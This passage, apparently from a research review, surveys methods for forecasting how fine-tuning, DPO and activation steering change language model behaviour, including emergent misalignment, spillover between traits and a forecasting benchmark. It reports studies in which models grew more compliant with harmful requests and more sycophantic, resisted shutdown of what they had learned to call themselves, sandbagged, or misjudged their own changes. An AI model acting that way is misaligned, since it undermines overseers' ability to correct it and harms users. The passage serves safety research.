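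To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci with DPO and sampled its responses before and after. Across the groups of features, the predicted and actual changes had an R² of 0.9. Goodfire, the company behind the research, describes this in *Predictive Data Debugging* as predicting behaviour "before you train". That is a fair description of the calculation, which uses only the preference data and the model before DPO. However, Goodfire is building the method into a product, and the R² of 0.9 needs some context.

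The R² is calculated across groups of features, all from one model trained on one dataset. The test prompts also came from Dolci, and the same autoencoder measured both the prediction and the outcome. The R² therefore shows that DPO changed the model's responses to Dolci prompts roughly as the preference pairs implied. It does not show how well the method would work on an unseen dataset, or whether it could predict which of two datasets would do more harm. A simpler predictor, such as word counts in the chosen and rejected responses, might also have done well, because DPO directly rewards the differences between those responses.

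Predictions about specific types of prompt were less accurate, with an R² of 0.58. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is because many of these types each make up only about 0.1% of the data. However, unwanted behaviour is easiest to miss in rare contexts. The method correctly predicted that the model would become more sycophantic about speculative physics, while scores on general sycophancy tests barely changed. It also identified prompts on sensitive subjects where the chosen responses contained more links. After training, the model produced more links on these subjects, and almost all the links the researchers checked were invented.

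The most important prediction for safety was that models would refuse less often after training. The method found many pairs in Dolci where the request was unsafe, often framed as fiction, and the chosen response complied while the rejected one refused. Four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters all complied more often after DPO with standard sets of harmful requests that did not come from Dolci. This is better evidence of spillover than the R², because the test used new prompts and measured harmful behaviour directly. But the paper presents these cases as some of the most interesting it found and does not report how many predictions failed, so a developer cannot tell how many false alarms to expect.

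The researchers also planted unwanted behaviours in the data to see whether they could remove them. In one test, they rewrote the responses to 5% of the prompts to mention goblins, and the trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its responses. Goodfire reports that the method identified the problem from the data. The test is useful because the researchers knew the right answer, but goblins are much easier to detect than a subtle change in honesty.

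The method's main advantage over Data2Behavior is that preference pairs indicate the direction in which training will change the model's behavior. An average activation can reveal that a dataset involves New York, but not whether training will make the model more or less favorable toward the city. Ordinary fine-tuning data have no rejected responses to compare against, and the DPO results do not show that the method would work as well without them.

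### Forecasting emergent misalignment

Two studies from 2026 reached different conclusions about whether internal measurements can predict emergent misalignment.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations before fine-tuning contain information about which questions will produce harmful answers afterwards. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-32B, one on risky financial advice and the other on either the same advice or insecure code. A language model scored the answers to each test question from 0 (harmful) to 100 (harmless). The researchers also ran the questions through the original model and predicted each question's average score from the activations, using a form of linear regression that ignores uninformative inputs.

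On questions not used to fit the predictor, R² ranged from 0.22 to 0.52. Compared with predicting the average score every time, the predictor reduced the typical error from 24.1 points to 16.4 in the best case, but only from 24.0 to 20.8 in the worst. Activations from the pretrained model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, worked about as well as those from the later version. Some questions may be more likely to draw a harmful answer from any model without effective safety training. Consistent with this, the pretrained model's scores had an average correlation of about 0.30 with the scores after fine-tuning.

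The predictor learns from the fine-tuned model's scores, so a developer must first train on the suspect dataset and test the resulting model. The predictor could then save effort by estimating scores for further questions. It cannot help the developer decide whether to train on the dataset in the first place, and the study did not test whether a predictor fitted to one dataset works for another.

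Zhang and colleagues also calculated something closer to a similarity measure, which was how much of each test question's activation lay along the main directions of the training prompts' activations. When this overlap was greater before fine-tuning, the question's activation changed more like those of the training prompts. At a middle layer, overlap explained 84% of the variation in this resemblance, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. At the last layer, it explained only 26%. Overlap can indicate which questions fine-tuning will affect in the same way as the training prompts. But it compares only prompts, and whether the effect is harmful depends on the responses the model learns to give.

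Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for a warning during training instead. Turner and colleagues had reported that a sudden turn in the path of a model's weights coincided with the onset of misalignment. Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with LoRA, alternating between risky and safe financial advice. To detect turns, they measured the change from LoRA's added weights at each step to those five steps earlier and to those five steps later, then took the cosine between the two changes. The cosine is −1 if the weights are moving in a straight line and +1 if they have fully reversed direction. They also tracked the length of the gradient and tested the model's behaviour every 25 steps.

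Neither measurement gave a consistent warning. The cosine rose sharply around step 200 of the first phase, but the model's behaviour did not change at that point. In later phases the cosine rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The gradients were generally longer during training on risky advice than on safe advice, which may mean that the risky advice required larger changes to the model. Gradient length did not show when broad misalignment would begin.

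An accidental difference in length between the safe and risky answers also misled the researchers at first. About 40 examples of safe advice, much longer than the risky ones, seemed to realign the model, which then resisted further risky training. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. A similarity measure based on the subject of the advice would have missed this difference, although it strongly affected the outcome.

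The two studies do not contradict each other, because Zhang and colleagues predicted which questions would go wrong in a model they had already tested, while Rao and colleagues tried to detect when misalignment would begin. The negative result is also limited. As *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes, the experiments varied the order of training, the capacity of the added weights and the length of the training texts, but all of them used the same model, and other signals might have worked better. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, training loss, a simpler measurement, tracked misalignment fairly well. Among runs on the same financial advice with different learning schedules, those with lower loss tended to be more misaligned, and the correlation between loss and alignment score reached 0.84 on 320 questions designed to test harmfulness. However,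 training loss is available only after training starts, and it measures how thoroughly a model has learned the data rather than whether the data are dangerous.

Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients could identify the insecure code itself. They took Qwen and Mistral models that had already become misaligned, collected their harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, and compared the gradients of these answers with those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure coding examples. The insecure code matched the harmful answers more closely than the secure code did, with an AUROC of 0.865 for Mistral but only 0.604 for Qwen. This suggests that insecure code and harmful answers push a model's weights in partly similar directions, even though the texts have little in common. But this is not a forecast, because both the gradients and the harmful answers came from models that had already trained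 on the insecure code. They also found that a match in one model does not always carry over to another model's answers.

If different harmful datasets changed the same parts of a model, developers might be able to monitor those parts when they try a new dataset. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, found some evidence of this in three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, fine-tuned separately on harmful advice about medicine, finance and sport. In each copy, they identified the five attention heads (components that move information between words) that contributed most to misalignment. Three of the five were the same in all the copies. Restoring the original output of the five heads lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 51% to 13% in the copy trained on financial advice, and from 39% to 23% in the one trained on medical advice. Finding these heads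 required comparing the fine-tuned models with the original, so the heads do not yet provide a warning before training.

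## How predictable is spillover from one trait to another?

Spillover between traits is partly predictable, but results from similar experiments predict it much better than measures of how alike two traits are. Hunter and colleagues raised 24 traits in language models, one at a time, and measured how the other 23 changed. The best predictor was the effect of the same training on other models. One of the next best doesn't depend on which trait was trained, which means that much of the spillover has little to do with similarity.

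### Raising one trait and measuring the rest

The traits include cooperation, honesty, care for the user, narcissism, power-seeking and claiming to be sentient. For each, Hunter and colleagues prepared 50 training questions and at least 100 test questions. They replaced questions whose answers also revealed other traits, so that scores for two traits would not rise together just because their tests overlapped.

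They tried to raise each trait in four ways. They instructed the model to show the trait through a system prompt, or put eight examples of the trait before each question (few-shot prompting). They also trained the model on 50 example answers (supervised fine-tuning), or used reinforcement learning to reward answers that showed more of the trait. They used three models, Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (which has not been trained as an assistant) and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B, but applied all four methods only to Qwen3.5-9B.

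Another language model judged every answer from 0 to 100, and spillover is the change in this score for a trait other than the trained one. Because scores near 0 or 100 have little room to move, the researchers first stretched the scale at its ends:

stretched score = log((score + 0.5) / (100.5 − score))

A rise from 90 to 95 then counts as 0.70, while a rise from 50 to 60 counts as only 0.40. They averaged the stretched scores and divided by their standard deviation, so a spillover of 1 is a change of one standard deviation. The average change in the other traits was typically about a quarter of the change in the trained trait.

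The table shows how well each predictor ranked the spillover from supervised fine-tuning, across all pairs of different traits in the three models.

| Predictor | Spearman's rho | What a developer needs first |
|---|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 | Other models trained on the same data |
| Drift | 0.58 | The same model trained for other traits |
| A system prompt asking for the trait | 0.58 | No training |
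| Reinforcement learning for the same trait | 0.42 | The same model trained by another method |
| Forecast by Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 | Definitions of the traits |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 | One or more neutral training runs |
| Correlations between human traits | 0.32 | Personality research |
| The model's own prediction | 0.24 | Definitions or examples of the traits |
| The mirrored effect, from B to A | 0.18 | The same model trained for trait B |

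Hunter and colleagues did each run once, so the table does not show how much the results would change with another random seed. They also excluded the 10 of 72 fine-tuning runs that failed to raise the target trait. Most of these were for agreeableness, care for animals, care for the user and neuroticism, so there is less evidence about the side effects of training a model to be kind.

The correlation of 0.71 is high, but two of the three models are versions of the same model, and all three learned from the same example answers. The result shows that a developer could forecast a dataset's effect on a new model by first fine-tuning other models on that dataset, but not that anyone could forecast the effect of a new dataset without such a trial. The next section describes a benchmark in which forecasters can also use results from weaker models.

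Testing with a system prompt takes much less compute, and it predicted spillover fairly well. Few-shot prompting did even better on the base model, with a correlation of 0.67, but was nearly useless on Qwen3.5-9B (0.16). The low figure for reinforcement learning is a further sign that side effects depend on the training method, as in the mathematics experiment of Huan and colleagues. The best predictor of spillover from reinforcement learning was reinforcement learning on the other models (0.63).

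### Drift

The drift forecast for a trait is its average change when other traits are trained, so the forecast for self-preservation is almost the same whether the trained trait is cooperation or honesty. It contains no information about how self-preservation relates to either, yet the correlation between drift forecasts and actual spillover is 0.58. Much of the pattern must therefore come from some traits tending to rise and others to fall whatever the training is for, which a measure of similarity between the trained and affected traits cannot explain.

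In Qwen3.5-9B, the average fine-tuning run raised claims of sentience by 0.72 and compliance with harmful requests by 0.56, and lowered care for the user by 0.99. These changes made the model more like its base version. Across the 24 traits, drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base model and the assistant on each trait, and at 0.72 after controlling for a general pull towards the middle of the scale. Fine-tuning seems to undo part of the training that turned the base model into an assistant. A developer with access to both versions could measure the difference between them before fine-tuning and use it to forecast drift, although Hunter and colleagues could check the relationship in only one model.

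They also fine-tuned each model on three neutral datasets, built the same way but not meant to encourage any trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, these runs raised claims of sentience by 0.15 and compliance with harmful requests by 0.15, and lowered care for the user by 0.34. These changes were in the same directions as the drift but much smaller. Across all traits and models, the correlation between the neutral shifts and drift was 0.46. The drift forecast may therefore capture more than the effect of fine-tuning itself. The forecast also depends on which 24 traits the researchers chose, since several, such as narcissism and claiming superintelligence, could plausibly push a model towards claiming sentience.

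Fine-tuning can cause little drift. In *Objective Matters* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems caused only modest shifts in a set of antisocial traits, most of them too small to distinguish from no change. Two other training methods caused almost no shift. One of them limits drift directly by penalising the model for moving away from its original predictions.

Spillover can also depend on which model wrote the example answers. In an earlier version of their experiment, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ordinary answers from three other models, without asking those models to show any trait. They compared the changes in Llama's traits with each source model's initial differences from Llama. The two were closely related when Qwen3-8B had written the answers (a correlation of 0.90) and fairly closely when GPT-4.1 mini had (0.71). With answers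 from a Nemotron model, the correlation was only 0.38, no better than chance. Two datasets about the same trait could therefore have different side effects if different models wrote them.

Spillover still depends partly on how traits are related. When the researchers subtracted the average spillover for each method and looked for traits that rose and fell together, they found three groups that were nearly the same in all three models. One contains narcissism, power-seeking, sycophancy and claims of superintelligence. In another, agreeableness and care for the user rise as punitiveness and spitefulness fall. The last contains honesty, cooperation and rule-based ethics. Together, the three groups account for about half of the variation. Self-preservation, one of the traits that matter most for safety, doesn't fit any of them.

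### Forecasts from definitions and psychology

Claude Opus 5.5, a language model that played no part in the training runs, could read the test questions and scoring rules but none of the results. Hunter and colleagues gave it ten sets of instructions, some of which told it to assume a particular theory, such as that fine-tuning mainly teaches a style of writing or that it shifts the model towards a certain character. The correlations between its forecasts and the results ranged from 0.21 to 0.35. Forecasts made without any theory were among the best, so none of the theories clearly helped. Claude also made a single forecast for all three models, so it could not have predicted the differences between them.

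One theory was that traits correlate in language models as they do in people. Claude matched each trait to its nearest equivalent in personality research and predicted spillover from the published correlations. The predictions correlated with measured spillover at a rho of 0.32 overall and about 0.41 for the pairs most strongly related in people. The method worked best for traits with a clear human counterpart, such as narcissism. For spillover onto self-preservation, the correlation was −0.14. The method also missed some very large effects. For example, training a model to sound certain lowered its agreeableness by 2.2, when the correlations in people predicted almost no change.

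The models were worse at predicting their own spillover than Claude was, even though some prompts showed them examples of the training data. They got the direction of the change right 60% of the time, compared with 64% for one of Claude's forecasts. It is hard to say how much better than guessing either figure is without knowing how often traits rose, fell or stayed the same.

Models are also poor at reporting such changes after they have happened. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) asked 213 publicly available fine-tuned models whether fine-tuning had made them safer, riskier or neither in various categories of harmful request. Without extra training for this task, the models were right 13% to 32% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Developers should not rely on a model's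 own account to forecast these changes or to replace testing.

### Harmless traits that raised harmful ones

Some of the largest side effects came from training for traits that sound harmless. The figures are averages over the three models, and each effect was positive in all three.

| Trained trait | Affected trait | Spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming sentience | Self-preservation | +1.10 |
| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.84 |
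| Willingness to take risks | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.65 |
| Cooperation | Punitiveness | +0.62 |
| Rule-based ethics | Self-preservation | +0.57 |
| Virtue ethics | Spitefulness | +0.56 |

These are the most extreme of several hundred pairs, so some would probably be smaller if the experiment were repeated. Drift may also explain part of them. Cooperation training raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and lowered care for the user by 0.52, while the average run on Qwen3.5-9B raised compliance by 0.56 and lowered care by 0.99. The comparison is rough because the cooperation figures cover all three models, but it suggests that training for many other traits would have caused much of the damage. Hunter and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests after any fine-tuning, and drift alone is enough reason to do so.

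Other work supports the link between claiming sentience and self-preservation. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) cites an earlier finding by Chua and colleagues that training models to claim consciousness changes their attitudes to being shut down, deleted and monitored. Hao and Ho then showed how specific such effects can be by fine-tuning five open models on short answers about what the word "I" refers to. Depending on the dataset, "I" meant the model's weights, the running process, the family of related models, its goal or its preferences. They removed any answer that expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgement.

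Each version became more likely to reject a proposal to end the thing it had learned to call itself. The average increase across the five models ranged from 8 percentage points for the goal to 52 for the running process. Resistance to ending the other things fell in 14 of 20 comparisons. The version trained to identify with its weights agreed to a shutdown 74% of the time if an identical copy would take over, but only 18% if an unrelated model would. The five datasets cover the same subject in the same format, so they would probably score as nearly identical on a measure based on topic or style, even though they changed the answers to the same proposal in opposite directions.

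A model's earlier training can also create spillover that no comparison of the fine-tuning data with the test would detect. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, trained Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B on documents about invented characters, each with two unrelated behaviours. One character, Ducky, explains science like a rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. Training on the documents alone left both behaviours at or near zero. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on only one of the behaviours, such as explaining science like a duck. The other behaviour appeared in 23% to 93% of relevant answers, depending on the character and the model. The same fine-tuning had no such effect on models that had not been trained on the documents.

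Two behaviours could be linked without any document mentioning both. One set of documents linked the duck style with discouraging friendships, and another linked discouraging friendships with recommending whisky as a present for classmates. Fine-tuning on the duck style then led Qwen3.5-9B to recommend whisky in 64% of relevant answers.

Fine-tuning on similar alternatives rarely revealed the hidden behaviour. For example, after training to explain science like Mickey Mouse, Qwen3.5-9B discouraged friendships in only 4% of answers. But system prompts asking for the first behaviour brought out the hidden one in 45% to 56% of answers, averaged over three prompts for each character. This supports using system prompts as a low-effort trial, because they can reveal associations already present in the model. The prompt still has to ask for the right behaviour, and the developer has to test for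 the side effect.

### Mirrored effects

In supervised fine-tuning, the effect of training for one trait on another poorly predicts the reverse effect. Hunter and colleagues used the effect of trait B on trait A to predict the effect of A on B, and found a correlation of 0.18 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.56 for reinforcement learning. Training for spitefulness raised power-seeking by 0.43, but training for power-seeking raised spitefulness by only 0.12. Training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, while training for narcissism lowered honesty and humility by 0.08. A developer who trains a test model to be spiteful and sees which harmless traits rise may therefore not learn which traits to avoid training for.

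Some asymmetry is inevitable when a trait is already close to 0 or 100 and can move in only one direction. The researchers excluded cases where this limit made a near-zero mirrored effect uninformative, so it cannot fully explain the asymmetry. Drift is another likely cause. If all training raises B by 0.5 and leaves A unchanged, the effects in the two directions will differ by 0.5, even if the traits influence each other equally. The theory of interference between tasks also allows for asymmetry without drift.

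Hahm and colleagues found a case of one-way spillover. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B to talk like a duck made it discourage friendships, but fine-tuning it to discourage friendships never made it talk like a duck. For the other two characters, training in this reverse direction did produce the first behaviour, in 100% and 97% of answers. One possible reason for the difference is that the training answers discouraging friendships were written in an ordinary style, which taught the model not to talk like a duck. The content of the training examples may therefore affect spillover as much as the relationship between the behaviours does.

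### Directions in the activations

One might expect training for opposite traits to move a model's activations in opposite directions. Hunter and colleagues tested this with an earlier version of their dataset and an older model, Qwen3-8B-Base. For each of 24 traits, they measured the average change in activations on 50 neutral prompts after fine-tuning, then calculated the cosine between every pair of changes.

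All 276 cosines were positive, ranging from 0.09 to 0.84. A shared direction made up about half the length of each change, so fine-tuning for any trait moved the model partly the same way. Even with this shared direction removed, traits that had opposite effects on behaviour were no more opposed in the activations than random pairs (p = 0.68). Only one of six trait groups from the earlier behavioural tests, the one related to empathy, also appeared in the activations more clearly than chance would explain.

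This is evidence against using the cosine between such directions to tell whether one trait will raise or lower another, but it is limited because it comes from one model with one run per trait. The directions are also available only after fine-tuning, so even a positive result would not have provided a forecast.

### Forecasting the effects of activation steering

Activation steering tests the same idea more directly. It changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights, by adding a chosen direction to its activations as it writes. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) studied 67 behaviours, such as empathy, asking for clarification and refusing risky requests. They found a direction for each behaviour by averaging the difference in activations across about 50 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair expressing the behaviour and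 the other suppressing it. They steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B at several strengths. A judge scored about 128,000 answers per model for every behaviour, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

Steering produced a statistically significant side effect in 33% to 50% of the behaviour pairs tested, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine between two steering directions is the same both ways, so it must get one of these effects wrong, as must any symmetric measure. The cosine explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects on behaviours held out of the fit. The best of several adjusted versions reached 23%, but the researchers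 could identify the best version for each model only after seeing the results. Some developers check a steering direction's cosine with the refusal direction, but this cosine did not correlate positively with the actual effect on refusal.

Ong and colleagues therefore represented the steered behaviour and the affected behaviour differently:

forecast(A → B) = (W v_A) · r_B

Here v_A is the steering direction for A, and r_B is a probe, a set of weights that estimates from a later layer's activations how strongly B is present. The matrix W predicts how a change at the steered layer will appear at that later layer. The researchers fitted W and the probes on 1,288 to 2,039 answers per model, all generated without steering.

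An invented example with two activations shows how the forecast can be asymmetric. Let v_A = (1, 0), v_B = (0.6, 0.8), r_A = (1, −1) and r_B = (0.5, 0.5), and suppose that W changes nothing. The cosine between the steering directions is 0.6 both ways, but the forecast is +0.5 for A's effect on B and 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 for B's effect on A.

The table compares this method with the ordinary cosine. The rank correlations measure how well each method ordered the side effects of a steered behaviour new to the forecast. The other rows show how often each method got the direction right for the tenth of side effects it predicted would be largest. Always predicting the more common direction would be right 50% to 58% of the time.

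| Measure | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, cosine | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Rank correlation, new method | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Correct direction, cosine | 66% | 75% | 67% |
| Correct direction, new method | 68% | 78% | 71% |

The new method ranked side effects better than cosine similarity, which failed at this task, but it was only slightly better at predicting their direction. On matched cases, its lead in predicting direction was 1 to 4 percentage points, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The new method also covers behaviours for which no steering direction works.

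The rank correlations in the table also cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could detect reliably. With all 67 behaviours included, the correlations fell to between 0.22 and 0.30. Repeated measurements of the behaviours in the table would correlate at 0.83 or higher, so most of the predictable pattern remains unexplained.

A simpler forecast was better than the new method at finding the largest side effects. It ranks behaviours by how much they change on average when the model is steered towards other things. Of the five behaviours it ranked highest for each new direction, 42% to 54% were among the most strongly affected, compared with 25% to 34% for the new method. The affected behaviour alone explained 34% to 49% of the variation in the size of side effects, and the steered behaviour alone explained only 5% to 15%. As with drift, knowing which behaviours change easily was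 more useful than knowing what the intervention was for. But the simpler forecast requires results from earlier steering experiments.

For safety, missed effects matter more than average accuracy. The 10% of side effects that the new method predicted would be largest included only 18% to 23% of the actual largest 10%. The method got the direction right for 90% to 97% of these, but a developer who checked only the flagged cases would have missed about four-fifths of the largest effects. On a set of ten safety-related behaviours, the method's rank correlation was 0.11 in Gemma-3-4B and 0.07 in Qwen2.5-7B, lower than the 0.13 and 0.18 from using each behaviour's average change.

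## Do forecasters that read the training data do better?

A language model can read a dataset and estimate what training on it will do, but it forecasts poorly on its own. Chen and colleagues got much better results by combining a model's reading of the data with records of earlier training runs, reaching an AUROC of 0.801 on new models and new datasets. Most of that accuracy comes from knowing which failures are common and how harmful a dataset is overall, and matching the dataset's content to a particular failure adds almost nothing.

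### The Alignment Forecasting benchmark

In September 2026, Chen and colleagues released a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning will make a failure mode (a type of misbehaviour, such as deception or flattery) more common. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes.

Ten of the datasets each contain 1,000 examples of one failure in one field, such as flattering business advice or financial forecasts that hide their uncertainty. The researchers removed any examples flagged by a language model acting as a safety monitor. Six more datasets contain checked answers to factual questions and should do no harm. The other 16 come from two public collections of chatbot training data, Dolci and UltraChat, and examples of failures make up 0% to 50% of each dataset.

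To measure a failure, the researchers gave the model 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned answer out of four, and sampled 20 answers to each. In one question, a user proposes putting all their savings into high-risk investments, and the misaligned answer praises the idea.

An outcome counts as harm only if it meets two conditions. The rise in misaligned answers must be statistically significant across the 200 questions, and it must also exceed the model's usual drift. The second condition is needed because a rise of only half a percentage point can be significant. To set the threshold, the researchers fine-tuned each model on the six harmless datasets and calculated

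threshold = average change + K × standard deviation of the changes

They chose K separately for each model so that at most about 5% of harmless runs would exceed the threshold. Suppose harmless training raises a model's rate of flattery by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and K is 3. A new dataset then exceeds the threshold only if it raises the rate by more than 2.5 points.

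The 426 test cases pair the five most capable models with nine new datasets. These datasets are less varied than they sound, since six are versions of UltraChat and the failure examples that the researchers wrote or added show only flattery or sandbagging (deliberately poor work). When the researchers drew 200 other random splits, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, so the result depends a good deal on which models and datasets are held out.

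### How the best forecaster works

The forecaster first uses a language model (GPT-5) as an auditor that can search and sample the dataset. The auditor typically reads 100 to 200 of the 1,000 examples and writes a report of at most 200 words on any harmful patterns. A second model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) reads the report, some of the examples and a definition of one failure, and scores from 0 to 100 how coherently the data push a model towards that failure. The forecaster averages five of these scores and combines the result with three other inputs.

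| Input | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | How often this failure emerged in earlier training runs | +0.96 |
| Match | The dataset's score for this failure | −0.50 |
| General push | The dataset's highest score for any failure | +2.40 |
| Starting rate | How often the model gives the misaligned answer before fine-tuning | −0.19 |

A logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, produces the forecast. If p is the probability of harm,

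log(p / (1 − p)) = −1.97 + sum of (weight × input)

where each input is the number of standard deviations above or below its average in the training cases. A case with average values for everything has a 12% probability of harm. If the match and the general push are both one standard deviation higher, the sum is −1.97 − 0.50 + 2.40 = −0.07, and the probability rises to 48%.

Chen and colleagues fitted the weights on cases from the 12 weaker models. They also tried more flexible methods, but those did worse on the stronger models. Unlike the activation method of Wang and colleagues, this forecaster doesn't need access to a model's internals, so it also works for closed models such as GPT-4.1.

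| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Regression with four inputs | 0.801 | 0.134 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four inputs | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Prompted models, given weaker models' results | 0.72 to 0.76 | – |
| Base rate of the failure alone | 0.713 | 0.153 |
| Inkling, an open model fine-tuned to forecast | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| Prompted frontier models | 0.48 to 0.65 | – |
| The target model forecasting its own changes | 0.448 | – |

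The regression also had a balanced accuracy of 69.7%, compared with 48.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51.0% for Claude Fable 5 when both were prompted without the extra inputs. Its Brier score was 0.134, better than the 0.17 from giving every case a 22% chance of harm. With the four inputs, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked cases almost as well as the regression, but its probabilities were so poorly calibrated that its Brier score was worse than the constant forecast's.

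The prompted models had some disadvantages. They read 100 raw examples instead of an auditor's report, although showing two of them more examples did not help. Their prompts gave the rule for counting harm but not each model's numerical threshold, whereas the regression learned from outcomes that reflected those thresholds. The models that forecast their own changes were less capable than the outside forecasters, so their low score may reflect weak forecasting in general rather than a particular difficulty predicting their own changes.

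### General push and topical match

The general push and the match to the specific failure have a correlation of 0.97, because a dataset that scores high for one failure tends to score high for all of them. A regression can divide the weight between such similar inputs almost arbitrarily, so the weights are only weak evidence that the general push matters most and that a closer match slightly lowers the risk. Chen and colleagues therefore refitted the regression with some inputs removed. The last column shows the average AUROC when all the cases compared concern the same failure.

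| Inputs | AUROC | AUROC within one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.713 | 0.500 |
| Base rate, starting rate | 0.736 | 0.700 |
| Base rate, starting rate, general push | 0.802 | 0.800 |
| All four | 0.797 | 0.792 |

(The last row is slightly below 0.801 because these versions used less training data.)

Reading the dataset raises the AUROC by about 0.07, and the general push alone gives all of this improvement. Keeping the match and dropping the general push works just as well, with an AUROC of 0.809, so the experiment doesn't show that one matters more than the other. It does show that a separate score for each failure is unnecessary. The match, which is the closest thing in this forecaster to a measure of similarity between the training data and the behaviour at risk, adds no useful information once the overall harmfulness of the dataset is known.

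The pooled result depends on the base rate, and without it the AUROC falls to 0.655. But a failure's base rate is the same for every dataset, so a developer can't use it to judge which of two datasets is more likely to cause deception, and its AUROC within one failure is exactly 0.5. The rise from 0.700 to 0.800 in that column is the best evidence that reading the training data helps with this choice, although the comparison mixes different models as well as different datasets.

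Reading the training data did not help with the reverse problem, predicting which failures a given dataset will cause. Among cases that share a dataset, the AUROC was 0.841 with or without reading. A dataset's general push is the same for every failure, so it could not have helped here, and adding the match made no difference. Chen and colleagues therefore describe their system as mainly an estimate of how hazardous a dataset is. The general push does indicate how widely the damage will spread, as it had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of failures that emerged after training on the dataset.

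### Why other models' results helped less here

In the trait study by Hunter and colleagues, the best predictor of spillover was the effect of the same training on other models. In the benchmark, forecasters with that kind of information did worse than the regression, which had none. The two findings are compatible because other models' results also helped in the benchmark, raising the AUROC of three prompted models from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76. Results from the first additional model provided most of the gain.

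The trait study's data made it easier to forecast from other models' results. For nearly every pair of traits, it had results from both of the other models, and two of its three models were versions of the same one. The benchmark let forecasters use only models weaker than the target, often from other families. Some datasets had been used to train only a few of these models, so forecasters sometimes had little evidence.

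The two studies also define the outcome differently. Hunter and colleagues predicted the size and direction of each change without removing drift, so a forecast gets credit for any change that fine-tuning tends to cause in all the models. The benchmark measures only whether a change exceeds the target model's own drift. Suppose the same dataset raises deception by 3 points in two models, but harmless training sets the threshold at 2 points for the first and 4 for the second. The first model's result predicts the second's change exactly, but wrongly predicts that it exceeds the threshold.

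The forecasting methods also differed. Hunter and colleagues used the other models' measured changes directly as the forecast, while in the benchmark a language model read a table of results and judged what they implied. The regression, by contrast, learned its weights from 2,336 past cases. A fairer test would add the weaker models' results to the regression as a fifth input, but Chen and colleagues do not report one. The scores are not comparable either, since the trait study's 0.71 is a rank correlation and the benchmark's 0.76 is an AUROC.

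The regression is also cheaper to use, because it needs no trial runs on the new dataset.

### Filtering the data

A forecast could also help a developer repair a dataset. Chen and colleagues built a filter that forecasts which failures a dataset will cause and gives the forecast to a language model, which removes the examples responsible. The filter repeats this until it no longer forecasts a raised risk of any failure.

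They first tested the language model on a mixture of 500 harmless answers, 250 pieces of flattering business advice and 250 examples of sandbagging in coding help. Without the forecast, it found only 2% of the sandbagging, or 9% with more neutral instructions. With the forecast, it found 21%, which is a clear improvement but still means it missed most of the sandbagging.

They then filtered 1,000 ordinary UltraChat conversations, removing 244. For comparison, they removed 244 at random instead. The table shows how many percentage points fine-tuning added to the rate of misaligned answers on the multiple-choice questions. Each figure is an average over 15 failures, with any fall counted as zero.

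| Model | No filtering | Forecast-based filtering | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Forecast-based filtering reduced misalignment in all three models, and slightly in a fourth, Qwen3.5-9B. Only the reduction in Qwen3.5-4B exceeded half a point, and the researchers elsewhere treat a change of half a point as too small to matter. Removing conversations at random worked better than filtering in GPT-4.1 but doubled misalignment in Qwen3.5-4B, which suggests the results are sensitive to which conversations happen to remain. When the researchers replaced 10% of the data with flattering advice, there was more to remove, and filtering cut misalignment by 26% in Qwen3.5-4B and 59% in Nemotron.

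Filtering the training data did not clearly help in conversation. The researchers tested GPT-4.1 with Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model holds a long conversation with the model being tested and another scores the tested model's behaviour from 1 to 10, where higher is more concerning. The average score was 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after training on the unfiltered data and 2.91 after training on the filtered data. Across 1,500 conversations per version, the 0.04 difference between the two fine-tuned versions was indistinguishable from zero. In shorter conversations of up to 10 turns, the filtered version had no advantage at all.

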